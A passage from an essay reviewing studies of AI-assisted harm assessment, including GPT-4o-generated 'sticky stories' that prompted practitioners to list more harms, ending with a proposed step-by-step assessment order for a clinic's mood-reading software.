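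But participants may also have become too comfortable. For every ten risks, the AI-assisted chatbot teams listed about seven benefits, compared with fewer than four in the other teams. They also saw more mitigations, though nobody had put any of these into practice. One participant gained confidence from seeing that "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks". But the chatbot and its engineers were imaginary, and the participants had thought of the mitigations themselves that day, some with the tool's help.

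A team at the clinic might likewise list a dozen remedies for the mood-reading software, such as training therapists not to rely on a low score, and leave the meeting reassured. But patients are no safer if the company has not agreed to change anything and the clinic has no money for training.

An experiment could test whether teams become less concerned because they understand the risks or because a long list reassures them. Researchers would give teams one product whose developer had already adopted effective remedies and another whose developer had only discussed them. Teams that understood the risks would be more comfortable with the first product, while teams that were merely reassured would be equally comfortable with both. Without such a test, lower anxiety is not evidence of a better assessment. In the earlier classroom study, students who assessed a video chatbot with ordinary forms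 became slightly more concerned, so an assessment can be useful without making people calmer.

### Reaching people who see no problem

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a study led by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, covers people without the interest in AI risks that workshop volunteers probably have. The researchers spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that had a dedicated responsible AI team, with templates, training and coaching. Most of the data scientists ignored the templates or filled in the minimum. When asked about possible ethical concerns, one immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspect that constant news about race and gender bias had led people to assume that a project without an obvious link to either was safe.

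Their response was the "sticky story", a generated harm scenario about the reader's own product. It is meant to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant, and each set of stories should cover different harms and people. The program has GPT-4o do the following:

1. List the stakeholders, including unexpected ones.
2. Write a story for each combination of stakeholder and type of harm.
3. Rewrite the stories to make them less typical.
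4. Add concrete detail to a varied selection of them, and keep the two most severe.

In one story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance. The lift breaks down and traps the one disabled employee who depends on it. An invented sticky story about the mood-reading software might involve a deaf patient. Facial movements can be part of the grammar in sign languages, and the software misclassifies them as signs of distress, so the therapist calls the emergency services and two police officers arrive at the patient's workplace.

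The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not especially committed to responsible AI. Each used two sections of a Microsoft form to assess one of their own projects. They completed the first section without stories. For the second, some read sticky stories and the others read plain stories that GPT-4o had written from a simple request.

| | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
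|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

In their introduction, the researchers say people spent "10 times more" time with sticky stories. Their figures show that it was twice as long as with plain stories, and about three times as long as the same people had spent on the first section, which is still a large effect. The two kinds of story were about the same length, so the extra time did not come simply from longer texts, though some people asked for additional stories.

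The section without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second. That makes it hard to say how much any story helps compared with none, but the order does not explain the difference between sticky and plain stories. The plain stories had almost no effect. Some people skimmed them, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a scenario into the form. An ordinary generated list may therefore do little for teams that would otherwise not think about harms.

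One participant began by dismissing responsible AI as irrelevant to programs that write code, and spent two minutes on the first section without listing a harm. This person called the sticky stories "very implausible", but then recognised that such a program could favour code written by English speakers. The five participants who already cared about responsible AI thought carefully about harms whichever stories they had, and the sticky stories made little difference to them.

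Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on training data. The three who had read plain stories reported little or nothing. People with something to report were the most likely to reply, so this is only weak evidence of a longer effect.

Sticky stories give a distorted picture of what is likely, because the program selects them for being shocking and unusual. In the researchers' own checks, done mostly by GPT-4o, 89% of the sticky stories were rated as relevant, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A manager who vividly remembers the police at the deaf patient's workplace may spend the budget on preventing that and neglect the more common problem of therapists who relax when they see a low score. The stories are better for prompting people to look for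 harms than for deciding which harms matter most.

### An order of steps for the clinic

These experiments suggest an order in which the clinic could assess the mood-reading software, though nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Each member of the team spends ten minutes listing harms alone, before anyone opens a model. A therapist might think of being distracted by the score, and a receptionist of relatives who walk into the camera's view. The experiment by Qin and colleagues gives this step indirect support, and most workshop participants preferred to work this way.

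2. Anyone who has written little or nothing reads two sticky stories about the software and tries again. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it comes from one small study and mostly concerns a single session. People with a full list can skip this step.

3. The team combines its lists and discusses them. When ideas run out, someone asks the model for a hint, such as "people off camera". Workshop participants liked hints, but no experiment has compared hints with complete suggestions.

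4. The team reads a generated set of uses, stakeholders and harms, and corrects, deletes and adds to it. Farsight provides the best evidence for this step, because its users found more harms alone immediately afterwards. The team should leave enough time to disagree with the model.

5. The model sorts the harms into groups and looks for similar incidents. Someone checks that it has not buried an unusual harm in a familiar group. This step rests on what users said they found helpful, and they disagreed about the incidents.

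6. The team shows the list to former patients and asks what is missing. None of these experiments involved the people a real product would affect. The earlier survey of the American public suggests that patients may add harms, and their claim to a say does not depend on whether they do.

7. The clinic measures how often the main harms would occur, for example by running the software on consenting patients' sessions without showing therapists the score. It can then count how many patients in crisis would have received a low score. To find out how therapists react to the score, it would need a closely supervised trial. The disagreement among Farsight's raters shows why a few people's guesses are not enough.

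8. The team writes a name and a date beside each remedy. When it decides whether to use the software, it ignores any remedy that has neither. This is a precaution against the unearned calm that the chatbot teams may have felt, and nobody has tested whether it works.

9. A month later, each member spends ten minutes listing the harms of a different product without help. None of these experiments included such a delayed test, so the clinic would have to compare the new lists with those from the first step to see whether its staff had learned anything that lasted.
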